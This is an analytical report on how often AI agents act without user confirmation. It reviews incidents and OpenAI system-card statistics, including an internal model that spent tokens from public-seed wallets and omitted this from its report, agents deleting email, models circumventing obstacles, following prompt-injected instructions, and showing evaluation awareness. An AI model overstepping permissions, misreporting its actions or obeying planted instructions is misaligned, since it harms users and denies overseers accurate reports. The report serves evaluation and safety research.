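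Yue was arguably too hard on herself. Her instruction was clear, and the agent had apparently followed similar ones for weeks. Her mistake was to rely on an instruction alone when the agent could delete her mail.

#### How good is the evidence?

Yue gave a firsthand account, quoted her own instruction and published a timestamped screenshot. She had little to gain from inventing a story that made her, an alignment director, look careless. One Tom's Hardware reader suspected a publicity stunt against a competitor but offered no evidence.

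The press articles about the case add very little to this, because they rest on her posts. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, should not be counted as a separate finding, because the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. The summary also describes OpenClaw as ignoring Yue's commands. That is fair for the messages she sent at the end, but for the original instruction it omits her explanation that the agent no longer had it.

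### The OpenAI model that spent someone else's tokens

Unlike Fowler's and Yue's cases, an incident inside OpenAI comes with an account of what the model considered before it acted. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the incident, based on a report that OpenAI published. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. Its task included getting the code to run on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Users pay a fee to run code there, in test tokens with little real-world value.

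The task gave the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers and failed. It then wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases were public. A recovery phrase is a set of words that can unlock a cryptocurrency wallet, like a password. One of the wallets held enough tokens to pay the fees, and the model used them.

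According to the logs, the model considered whether it had permission to use the account. It decided the spending was acceptable because the recovery phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It finished the task but left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out only on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI saw the main risk in the model's reasoning. The model had judged that the spending would do little harm, and acted as if the wallet's owner had agreed. It recognised that permission was an issue but decided the matter itself, which is a different failure from losing an instruction or misreading a button. Its point about the tokens' value was reasonable, since nobody lost much, but the purpose of asking is to leave that judgement to the account's owner.

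The research model's omission of the payment from its final report may be more worrying than the payment itself. Operator told Fowler about the eggs afterwards, and Yue saw the deletions as they happened. But nobody reading the research model's report had a reason to look for a payment, and three months passed before anyone did.

This incident is limited evidence about products people use. The model was internal, and OpenAI had not told any customer that the model would ask before paying. The fault was spending without permission, which is broader than skipping a promised confirmation. The evidence also comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish from its logs, though the company had little reason to make its own model look worse than it was.

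OpenAI responded with two measures that don't depend on the model asking for permission. It blocked models from connecting to the internet during similar tests, and it expanded its monitoring to cover all model activity and immediately alert security staff if a model goes online without permission.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who had said the agent must ask | Evidence | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
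| Operator buys eggs, February 2025 | OpenAI, in public and apparently in the model's instructions | Journalist's article, with a card alert and an itemised bill | OpenAI admitted a mistake |
| Comet buys a watch, August 2025 | Unclear; press reports of a rule that may be more recent | Staged test by a security vendor, without run counts | None in Guardio's report |
| OpenClaw deletes email, February 2026 | Yue, in the chat | Her own posts and a timed screenshot | None in Windows Central's or Tom's Hardware's report |
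| OpenAI research model spends test tokens, June 2026 | Nobody; the task gave no permission to spend | OpenAI's report, based on internal logs | OpenAI disclosed the incident, cut internet access in similar tests and expanded monitoring |

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Published stories don't report how many times agents should have asked for confirmation or how many times they failed to, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them.

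Only two cases in the table, the eggs and the inbox, were missed approvals in ordinary use. If one such failure in every 1,000 becomes public, these two represent about 2,000 failures. If only one in 100,000 becomes public, they represent about 200,000. Suppose agents should have asked for approval ten million times over the same period. The failure rate would then be 0.02% under the first assumption and 2% under the second. These figures are invented, and nothing in the published cases makes one set more plausible than the other.

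The cases that become public aren't typical either. Fowler had a newspaper column where he could describe what happened. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed, and much of its appeal was that an expert in AI safety had lost control of her own agent. An accountant who lost the same emails would probably have told only a few friends. Users have nothing to report when an agent asks for approval as it should, and some failures go unnoticed, especially if the user would have approved the action anyway.

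Guardio did not publish how many times it ran its test, but the number would have done little to establish how often Comet pays without approval. If Comet had paid in one run out of five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would extend from below 1% to about 72%. Even a precise rate would apply only to that shop and that request.

A user's own record can mislead in the same way. After a series of trials with no failures, statisticians sometimes use a rule of thumb that the true failure rate is probably below three divided by the number of trials. Yue didn't say how many times she had used OpenClaw on her toy inbox, but if it was 60, the rule would have put the failure rate at probably below 5%. The rule assumes that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. Her weeks of success were good evidence about small inboxes, but her real inbox was so much larger that the software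 handled the session differently.

Companies' own disclosures have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, set up a voluntary scheme and came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. A month later, Grigera Naón counted 19 incidents on the company's public list. The wallet incident was added in that period but had happened in June, so the higher count doesn't mean that OpenAI's models misbehaved three times as often in October. The list also covers much more than missed confirmations, including models that accessed data without permission. It might leave out minor unapproved purchases, such as an order for the wrong socks, because they don't seem concerning enough.

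Records of ordinary use would be a better source, and the makers hold them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for misbehaviour in real conversations, based on how users respond. Such a search could pick up Yue's "Stop don't do anything", but it would be less likely to catch actions the user never noticed or never objected to. To measure how often agents act without approval, a maker would have to take a random sample of sessions, find every action that needed approval, and check whether the user had given it.

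## How often do agents ask for confirmation when they should?

In OpenAI's published tests, its agents asked for confirmation in roughly nine out of ten cases that called for it, and in nearly all the cases that involved a payment. These figures measure confirmation recall, which is the share of cases calling for confirmation in which the agent asked for it. An agent with 92% recall asks in 92 out of 100 such cases and goes ahead without asking in the other eight.

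Recall does not count needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its users would soon give up on it. OpenAI warns developers that its GPT-6 Astra model may stop to ask a question when the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on.

Recall also doesn't measure what happens after the agent asks. A confirmation request doesn't protect a user who clicks yes without reading it, or one who reads it but sees the wrong price, as Fowler might have.

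### How much a confirmation can prevent

Without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors in OpenAI's 100-task test, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe. Because the sample was small, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly have been from about 2% to 11%.

OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by approximately 90%. If the reduction applied equally to all mistakes, Operator would still make about one serious mistake in every 200 tasks. Someone who gave it ten tasks a week could expect one roughly every 20 weeks.

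OpenAI did not explain how it arrived at a 90% reduction in risk, and the figure is optimistic. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks for it and the user notices that something is wrong. Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, so users would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes it showed them to cut the risk by 90%. If they had caught only half, the risk would have fallen by 46%.

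This calculation also assumes that Operator was as likely to ask for confirmation when it had made a mistake as when it hadn't. That is doubtful, because one misunderstanding can cause both the mistake and the failure to ask. An agent that mistakes a "Buy now" button for an early step in the checkout will place an order the user didn't want, and it won't ask first because it hasn't identified the click as a purchase. If mistakes and failures to ask tend to occur together, confirmations prevent less harm than the recall score implies.

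### The scores in 2025

OpenAI published Operator's 92% confirmation rate on 23 January 2025, about two weeks before the agent bought the eggs. The test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. If every task counted equally, Operator failed to ask for confirmation in about 49 of them.

Operator's 92% average could include a much lower score in one category. For example, a score of 60% in one category and 94% in each of the other 19 would average 92%. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for payments at the time. In May, it reported that the o3 version of Operator "now" asked before 100% of the financial transactions in the test. The word "now" suggests that the original version had missed some.

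Fowler described at least three consequential actions in his week with Operator: a restaurant booking, a change to a privacy setting and the egg order. If Operator had a 92% chance of asking before each one, there was about a 22% chance that it would skip at least one confirmation, so Fowler was not especially unlucky.

OpenAI published these test scores for its agents in 2025:

| Date of publication | Original Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
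|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 92% | | |
| May 2025 | | 94% | |
| July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

The o3 version scored 94%, compared with 92% for the original. It failed to ask for confirmation a quarter less often, but in a test of 607 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by two points. OpenAI kept the original model in its API, the service through which other companies build products on its models, so those companies' agents stayed at 92%.

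When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in July, it also retested both versions of Operator, and both scored lower than before. Neither version had probably become worse. OpenAI may have changed the test or the scoring, or results may vary that much between runs. In any of these cases, a gap of one or two points between models means little, and the 2025 scores don't show clear progress.

OpenAI added that 91.0% was an underestimate for ChatGPT agent because "a large fraction of the failures are false negatives", meaning that the test failed the agent in many cases where it had behaved properly. OpenAI did not say how many. If half the recorded failures were scoring errors, the true figure would be about 95.5%, and if two-thirds were, it would be 97%. The claim is believable, since it can be hard to judge whether a vaguely worded question is a request for approval. But the same difficulty could lead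 a test to pass an agent that should have failed, and OpenAI commented only on the failures.

ChatGPT agent did much better on the actions OpenAI considered critical. It asked for confirmation before 100.0% of both financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes communications. The confirmations it missed were therefore mostly for less critical actions.

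OpenAI wanted ChatGPT agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, rather than ask for confirmation. It refused in 89% of tests, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for its o3 version. An agent that fails to refuse a transfer can still ask before making it, so an unapproved transfer requires both safeguards to fail. The same flaw might cause both failures, so multiplying their rates could understate the risk.

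### A new test in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI replaced the test with what it described as a new, improved version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports scores on the new test for the company's latest model and two earlier ones. These scores cannot be compared with those from 2025. If a model scores 94% on the new test and ChatGPT agent scored 91% on the old one, the newer model may be better or the new test may be easier.

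OpenAI previously trained the model on a single policy for when to ask for confirmation. It now puts the policy in the system prompt and trains the model to follow whatever policy the prompt contains. This lets OpenAI fix a gap in the policy without retraining the model, and lets developers adjust the policy for their own products. Another company's agent may use the same model as ChatGPT but ask for confirmation more or less often, so OpenAI's scores may not apply to it.

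OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) repeat the table. The July version covers seven models. A score of 1.00 means 100%.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
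| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Scores for general confirmation hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI's models became much more capable. The newest ones still failed to ask for confirmation in six or seven of every 100 cases where they should have.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, scored lower on financial transactions than both GPT-5.5 and Luna, the cheapest model in Sol's family. Whether this was a real decline depends on the size of the test, which OpenAI has not published. A score of 0.98 would mean one failure in a test of 50 payments, or about ten in a test of 500.

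Other results in the same system card make a real decline more plausible. OpenAI found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did. Sol also scored 0.83 on a test of whether a model avoids overwriting the user's work, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had been trying to make the model more autonomous without extra instructions to be cautious. Both tests concern how readily the model acts without permission, though neither counts confirmations.

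These scores are also less precise than they look. OpenAI rounds them to two decimal places, so a model could miss one question in 200 and still get 1.00. The scores for the older models are identical in all three system cards, which suggests that OpenAI copied them instead of repeating the test. Rerunning the test in July 2025 showed how much the scores could vary, but the 2026 tables don't show this variation.

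In September 2026 OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra did something the user hadn't intended when the instructions were ambiguous. The safety and alignment chapters of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have no section on user confirmations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's summary that the GPT-6.2 models, released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents. That is some reassurance that the newer models have not become more reckless, but it can't be turned into a recall figure.

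OpenAI's scores don't show how well other companies' agents do, and recall may not be the right measure for them. Anthropic forbids Claude in Chrome from buying anything, so a test of purchases should measure how often Claude refuses. Google's agent may ask the user to take over and pay, so a fair test would have to count handing over the checkout as a success.

### What the scores mean over many actions

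A recall score describes a single action, but people use agents repeatedly. Suppose an agent takes ten consequential actions and has a 92% chance of asking before each one. The chance that it asks every time is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so there is about a 57% chance that it acts at least once without asking. In general, an agent with recall *r* that takes *n* consequential actions has a 1 − *r*ⁿ chance of acting at least once without asking.

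| Recall | Chance of a missed question in 10 actions | Chance of a missed question in 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 57% | 98% |
| 98% | 18% | 64% |
| 99.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% on payments. Someone who has an agent order groceries every week makes about 50 purchases a year, so at that rate there would be a 64% chance that the agent places at least one order without asking for confirmation. Rounding alone means the chance could be anywhere from 53%, if the true score was 98.5%, to 72%, if it was 97.5%. The row for 99.5% shows the lowest score that OpenAI would round up to 1.00. Even at that score, about one customer in five would have at least one unconfirmed order over the year.

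An agent that fails to ask for confirmation does harm only if the user would have said no. Most weekly grocery orders are presumably what the customer wanted, so many of these failures would be harmless.

The table also assumes that the actions are independent, meaning that whether the agent asks about one purchase has no bearing on whether it asks about the next, which may be far from true. Suppose an agent always asks at 92% of shops and never asks at the other 8%, perhaps because their checkout pages have an unusual layout. Its recall across all shops is 92%, but a customer who places ten orders at one randomly chosen shop has an 8% chance of a missed question, not 57%. The 8% of customers who are affected, however, get no question on any of their ten orders.

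In both cases, the agent fails to ask for confirmation an average of 0.8 times per customer. If the misses are independent, they are spread thinly over many customers, but if they are clustered, a few customers get most of them. Real use probably falls between the two. Someone who has the agent order from the same shop every week is closer to the clustered case, and someone who uses it for bookings, emails and purchases on many different sites is closer to the independent one.

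Because of clustering, the table overstates how many people are affected, but it could understate the number when sessions are long. OpenAI tested its dots, agents that stay on and keep working between requests, on chains of related tasks in which the limits on what they could do often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged an action for going beyond the task in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with 12. If each task had carried the same independent risk, the figure for 12 tasks would have been about 14%. The difference could be due to chance, and the flagged actions were moderate oversteps of any kind, none of them severe. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that agents are as careful late in a long session as they are at the start.

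### Why 100% in a test is not certainty

A perfect score is reassuring only if the test was large. If an agent fails to ask before 10% of payments, its chance of getting through 30 test payments without a failure is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. That is unlikely but possible, so 30 payments without a failure can't confidently rule out a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The rule of thumb applied to Yue's weeks of success gives about the same answer, since three divided by 30 is 10%.

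OpenAI's original test divided 607 tasks among 20 categories, an average of about 30 each. The number of payment tasks could have been much higher or lower, and OpenAI has not published it. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether o3 Operator's 100% score on payments in May 2025 meant a failure rate below 10% or below 1%.

OpenAI does give the number for a small test of dots in which something changed partway through a task. In 17 cases the change was to the agent's permissions, and the agent responded correctly every time. This is a good result, but it is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 16%.

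It takes a large test to show that an agent is highly reliable at asking for confirmation. To show with 95% confidence that it skips fewer than 1% of confirmations, a tester needs about 300 cases without a failure, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. At a 0.1% rate, a person who shops weekly through the agent has about a 5% chance of a skipped confirmation in a year.

Repeating the same test cases doesn't show how reliably an agent will handle new ones. ChatGPT agent's 99.9% score on high-stakes communications can't have come from 30 trials, because a single failure would have lowered it to 96.7%. If the score is a simple percentage, OpenAI must have run at least 667 trials, but it may have reached that total by repeating a smaller set of cases. An agent that handles 30 checkout pages correctly 100 times each has shown that it is reliable on those pages, but the 3,000 trials are weak evidence of how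 it will handle a page it hasn't seen.

In ChatGPT agent's system card, OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Its usual margins of error reflect how much the model's performance varies between attempts at the same problem, but not all the variation between problems, so they can be too narrow for small tests, especially when scores are close to 0% or 100%. OpenAI's payment scores are nearly all close to 100%, and it publishes them without margins of error.

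Even a large test has to resemble the sites and requests that agents will handle for users. OpenAI warned in Operator's system card that a score of 100% in an evaluation doesn't guarantee the same performance in real use. The warning was about refusing harmful requests, but it applies equally to confirmations, because a test can include only the kinds of checkout its designers thought of, and shops often redesign their pages.

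Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. When OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would handle coding tasks from OpenAI employees, the model's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation in 8.83% of runs. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.75%. OpenAI reports more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz expects this to make test results more misleading. There is no direct evidence that the models ask for confirmation more often when they think they are being tested. If they do, their recall with real customers is lower than their published scores.

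## How do agents behave when instructions are ambiguous or a page is hostile?

When instructions are ambiguous or a page is hostile, agents act without approval more often than their confirmation recall scores suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 98% of payments in OpenAI's standard test. When OpenAI gave the same model vague instructions in simulated workplaces, it made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without a confirmation policy and in 7.4% with one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still made them in 4.3% of cases with the policy.

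### OpenAI's simulated workplaces

In the test OpenAI describes in Astra's system card, the model works in realistic applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks use ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes. But the model can complete every task safely, so it never has to overstep to succeed.

Suppose a user asks an agent to renew "the design licence", but the company has two, one for five people and one for fifty, and the agent can pay for either. The agent could safely look up which licence is about to expire, or ask the user. If it guesses and pays for the wrong one, it has made an unauthorised transaction, even though the user did want to renew a licence.

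OpenAI tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, which users get by default. The table shows how often each harmful outcome occurred.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
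| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sol's 38.0% rate for transactions is twice its overall rate, which would be impossible if OpenAI had calculated both over the same tasks. The transaction rate must therefore cover a smaller group, presumably the tasks in which the model could have spent money.

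### Where the policy helped

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It had a similar effect on the two cheaper models in Sol's family, lowering Luna's rate from 33.5% to 5.3% and Terra's from 24.6% to 4.6%.

The policy removed only a little over a third of Astra's failures, largely because Astra had fewer to remove. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions as well as to follow the policy, and Astra did slightly better without the policy than Sol did with it. Astra's improvement is also less certain than Sol's. OpenAI doesn't give the number of transaction tasks, and it would take about 640 runs with the policy and 640 without to be confident that a fall from 6.8% to 4.3% wasn't chance, while a few dozen would be enough for a fall as large as Sol's.

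OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly less likely" than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. Without the policy, Sol made them more than five times as often as Astra, but with it, less than twice as often. The second comparison applies to people using the default settings, under which even Terra almost matches Astra.

The policy had no measurable effect on how often Astra disclosed data. The rate was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that an agent can disclose data while doing exactly what the user approved. For example, it may ask whether to send a report to a client and get a yes, when neither of them has noticed a page of salaries at the back. This can't be the whole explanation, since the policy did reduce Sol's disclosure rate from 14.1% to 8.8%.

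Messages were also harder to control than purchases. With the policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised external communication fell by only about a third. The policy requires approval for only some communications, so an agent has to decide whether each message needs it, whereas with a purchase it only has to recognise that it is about to spend money.

### Why Sol passed one test and failed the other

Sol failed 2% of the time on the standard test and 38.0% of the time in the workplace test without the policy. Most of that gap comes from the missing policy, which Sol presumably had in the standard test, since OpenAI now puts it in the system prompt. With the policy, Sol failed 7.4% of the time in the workplace test, which is a fairer comparison but still almost four times the standard test's rate.

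The standard test measures whether the agent asked for confirmation, while the workplace test measures whether something harmful happened. An agent could ask "Shall I renew the design licence?", get a yes, and renew the wrong one. It would pass a test of whether it asked, but the payment would be unauthorised because the user had approved a different purchase.

An agent that is willing to follow the confirmation policy may still pay without asking if an ambiguous message leads it to misjudge what the user agreed to. For example, it may take the user's message "Fine, go ahead with the renewal" as approval to renew one licence when the user was referring to another.

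OpenAI made the workplace tasks deliberately difficult, so Sol's 7.4% rate of unauthorised transactions on them does not apply to ordinary orders. A request for a named product from a named shop is probably closer to the standard test, while "Sort out the team's subscriptions" is closer to the workplace one. People are likely to make more requests of the second kind as they come to trust agents.

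### Comparisons with Claude and GPT-6.2

When it launched Astra, OpenAI reported that the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a different internal benchmark, which covers difficult business tasks. Tenten, a blog for developers, gives the rates as 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra, which is consistent with the 89% reduction. Astra's 2.4% rate and the 74.7% reduction imply a rate of about 9.5% for Claude.

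That would put Claude well ahead of Sol and well behind Astra, but it is weak evidence about purchases. OpenAI's examples of the tasks are exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely and deleting data. OpenAI also used the benchmark while training Astra, so it could have corrected Astra's weaknesses, an advantage Claude didn't have. Anthropic bans purchases in Claude in Chrome, so the model's own judgement about payments matters less there.

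OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to Mowshowitz. Users often have only the agent's report to rely on when deciding whether to confirm an action. If an agent couldn't find the requested item and chose a substitute without saying so, the user may approve an order they would have refused.

### Overstepping without an attacker

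Small changes to a harmless request can make an agent overstep. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built software to search for such changes. For an ordinary computer task, a language model generates a description of a harm that could plausibly occur and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. The software then has an agent carry out the new request, checks the agent's actions for harm, and tries another wording if it finds none. Every version must stay realistic and harmless, and nobody plants hostile instructions for the agent to find.

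In one case, a user asked an agent for an account with limited access to a computer over SSH, a system for logging in remotely. The agent turned on password logins for every account on the machine, which made the whole computer easier to break into. A sensible confirmation policy would have required the agent to ask before changing a setting that affected everyone.

The researchers began with 361 reworded requests. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, eventually did something harmful in up to 72.5% of the cases that involved only the operating system and 60.8% of those that involved several applications. The software chose requests that seemed likely to cause trouble and kept rewording them, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use. They show that changing a few words is often enough to turn a harmless request that works well into one that doesn't. The wordings that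 led Haiku to do harm also caused harm when the researchers gave them to other companies' agents.

Jones and colleagues count a harmful action only if the agent's written reasoning shows that it was working towards that outcome. This excludes simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save". Their results are especially relevant to confirmation because an agent that plans to change a setting can ask the user first.

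OpenAI's own tests also suggest that unclear limits cause more trouble than clear ones. In a small test of 49 cases where something changed partway through a task, OpenAI's dots handled every explicit change to permissions correctly. OpenAI flagged the dots in four cases, but the limits in those were somewhat ambiguous, so the agents may not be to blame for all four.

How often a model oversteps also depends heavily on where the test begins. Astra never circumvented a restriction in the simulated workplaces. In another test, OpenAI started each run just after the model had met an obstacle, such as a message denying it access. Astra looked for a way around the obstacle in 19% of runs, and Sol did in 64%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that might have stopped the model. But an agent in daily use will meet many obstacles, including sold-out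 products and declined cards, so a test with few obstacles will make it look more obedient than it is.

### Pages that try to redirect the agent

On a hostile page, someone wants the agent to fail. Comet bought a watch from a fake shop even though the site contained no instructions aimed at the agent. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts such instructions in content the agent reads, and can keep trying.

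Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, worked with OpenAI to measure how well Astra resists such attacks. They used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that were writing code, using tools or operating a computer. The attacks were meant to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised financial transactions. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

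If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those figures would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. But some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, and an attacker who finds an easy one can reuse it on other people. The 8.5% covers all four kinds of harm, so the figure for payments alone could be higher or lower.

Astra did better still in OpenAI's internal test, where it resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for Sol. But Astra was also trained with GPT-Red, the software behind those attacks, so Gray Swan's attacks are a better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

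It matters more for a browser agent to resist attacks in outside content than malicious requests typed by a user, because an agent that shops or reads email can't avoid outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content.

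#### Confirmation as a second line of defense

Because some attacks succeed, OpenAI also relies on user confirmation, as it has since Operator. When asked to confirm a payment, the user, who hasn't been fooled by the page, may well notice that they don't recognise the recipient.

An agent's two defenses, resisting a hostile page and asking the user to confirm, can fail together because both depend on the same model. An attack that makes the model treat a payment as part of the task might also make it treat the payment as already approved.

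A test of dots gives some idea of how the two defenses work together. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent the agent 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks meant to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red wrote the attacks and could search the confirmation policy for gaps. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and informed or asked the user, which is how confirmation is supposed to work. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks the agents dismissed on their own and how many they stopped only because they asked the user.

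Human testers had more success when they tried to mislead dots in email, calendar, shopping and business tasks. They found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the cases it retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission. OpenAI released dots with some known vulnerabilities. It judged this acceptable because the attacks were often hard to repeat and typically needed a lot of preparation and either advanced techniques or a very permissive request from the user. Users who give an agent broad discretion therefore make it easier to attack.

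Cheaper models may be more likely than OpenAI's flagship to follow hostile instructions. In a test, OpenAI planted posts on a simulated message board urging the agent to act improperly, for example by revealing private information or approving access it shouldn't. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of the runs in which it found the board, and Astra never did. GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost model from the same generation as Astra, followed them in 11%.

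### An independent test of ordinary requests

Outside researchers have found much higher failure rates, though with older models. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks that all begin with a harmless request. In some, the danger is already on the screen, such as a phishing site or a deceptive pop-up. In others, the agent creates the danger by carrying out the request, for instance by forwarding someone outside the company a document that contains passwords.

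The agents worked on a simulated desktop and failed only if they caused a specific harm. An agent that opened a phishing page but entered no personal details still passed. Agents could thus avoid failure by stopping to ask before they submitted anything.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks, and the more capable Claude 4.5 Opus in about 48%. Most of the other systems, including several open-source agents, caused harm in more than 90%. These figures describe agents from late 2025, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

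The headline rates may also overstate how often an agent fails on a single attempt. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted the task as a failure if harm occurred even once. Sonnet's failure rate per run could be as low as 24%, if it failed only once on each affected task, or as high as 73%, if it failed every time. For Opus, the range is 16% to 48%, and even 16% is too high for an agent with access to someone's email and bank card.

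The 50 pop-up tasks come closest to testing whether agents consent to things the user never approved. The user had asked for something else, and an agent failed if it clicked the option to trust the pop-up instead of the one to reject it. Sonnet did so at least once in 94% of these tasks and Opus in 44%.

OS-BLIND measures harm, though, and some of its failures involve steps the user did request. If a user asks an agent to log in to a site that turns out to be fake, the agent has permission to log in, but the user would withdraw it if they knew the site was fake. A confirmation request would help only if the agent pointed out what was wrong, because the user would still say yes to "Shall I log in?"

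#### Caution that fades after the first steps

Ding and colleagues found that the models acted cautiously mostly in the first few steps of a task and rarely later. This is a problem for purchases, because the step that needs approval usually comes last.

General safety instructions in the system prompt gave only limited protection, while OpenAI's confirmation policy removed most of Sol's unauthorised transactions. The tests and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a confirmation policy may be easier to follow because the model only has to detect that it is about to buy, send or delete something, rather than that something is dangerous. OpenAI had also trained its models to follow such policies, which may have contributed to the difference.

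In some systems, one model divides the user's request into smaller tasks and another carries them out on the screen. Sonnet's failure rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7% when it worked in such a system. The second model sees only its own small task, which may look harmless, and Sonnet couldn't work out the user's original aim even when the researchers gave it all the tasks together. An agent in that position would also struggle to judge whether the user had approved a purchase. Dots often delegate work to other agents in a similar way, although they use a much newer model. Dots had a severe failure in 0.84% of cases on a harder version of OpenAI's workplace test, which kept the cases most likely to go wrong.

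## Why does an agent skip the confirmation?

Operator and OpenClaw probably failed for different reasons. Operator apparently still had its instruction to ask before any purchase when it bought Fowler's eggs, but didn't follow it. OpenClaw had probably lost Yue's instruction to wait by the time it began deleting her email. Neither explanation is certain, because nobody has published a full log of either session and other causes could produce the same result.

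### Misreading the screen

An agent that mistakes "Place order" for a step that leads to the final price will click it without asking, because it doesn't yet see a purchase to confirm.

Operator misread screens, missing a minus sign on Comcast's page and giving Fowler the wrong total for the eggs. But an agent can misread a total and still recognise the button that places an order. Operator also turned down a membership offer on its way through Instacart, which suggests that it recognised a checkout. Its report of the purchase afterwards is weaker evidence, since shops normally show a confirmation page after an order and Operator may not have recognised the purchase until it saw that page.

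This cause doesn't explain the other cases well. Comet found the right buttons by reading the fake shop's code, and OpenClaw's notes described the deletions it was about to make.

An agent can also read the screen correctly and never consider whether to click. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call this execution-first bias. In one of their tests, a user asked an agent to post the contents of a text file as a comment. The file contained a death threat. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, quoted the threat in its written reasoning and then worked out where to click and which keyboard shortcuts would copy it. At a checkout, an agent with this bias could correctly identify the order button and consider only where to click.

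### Treating the request as permission

People who ask for a result usually want the steps that lead to it, so an agent has good reason to infer some permission from a request. The agent makes a mistake when it extends that permission to a step the user wanted to decide on personally.

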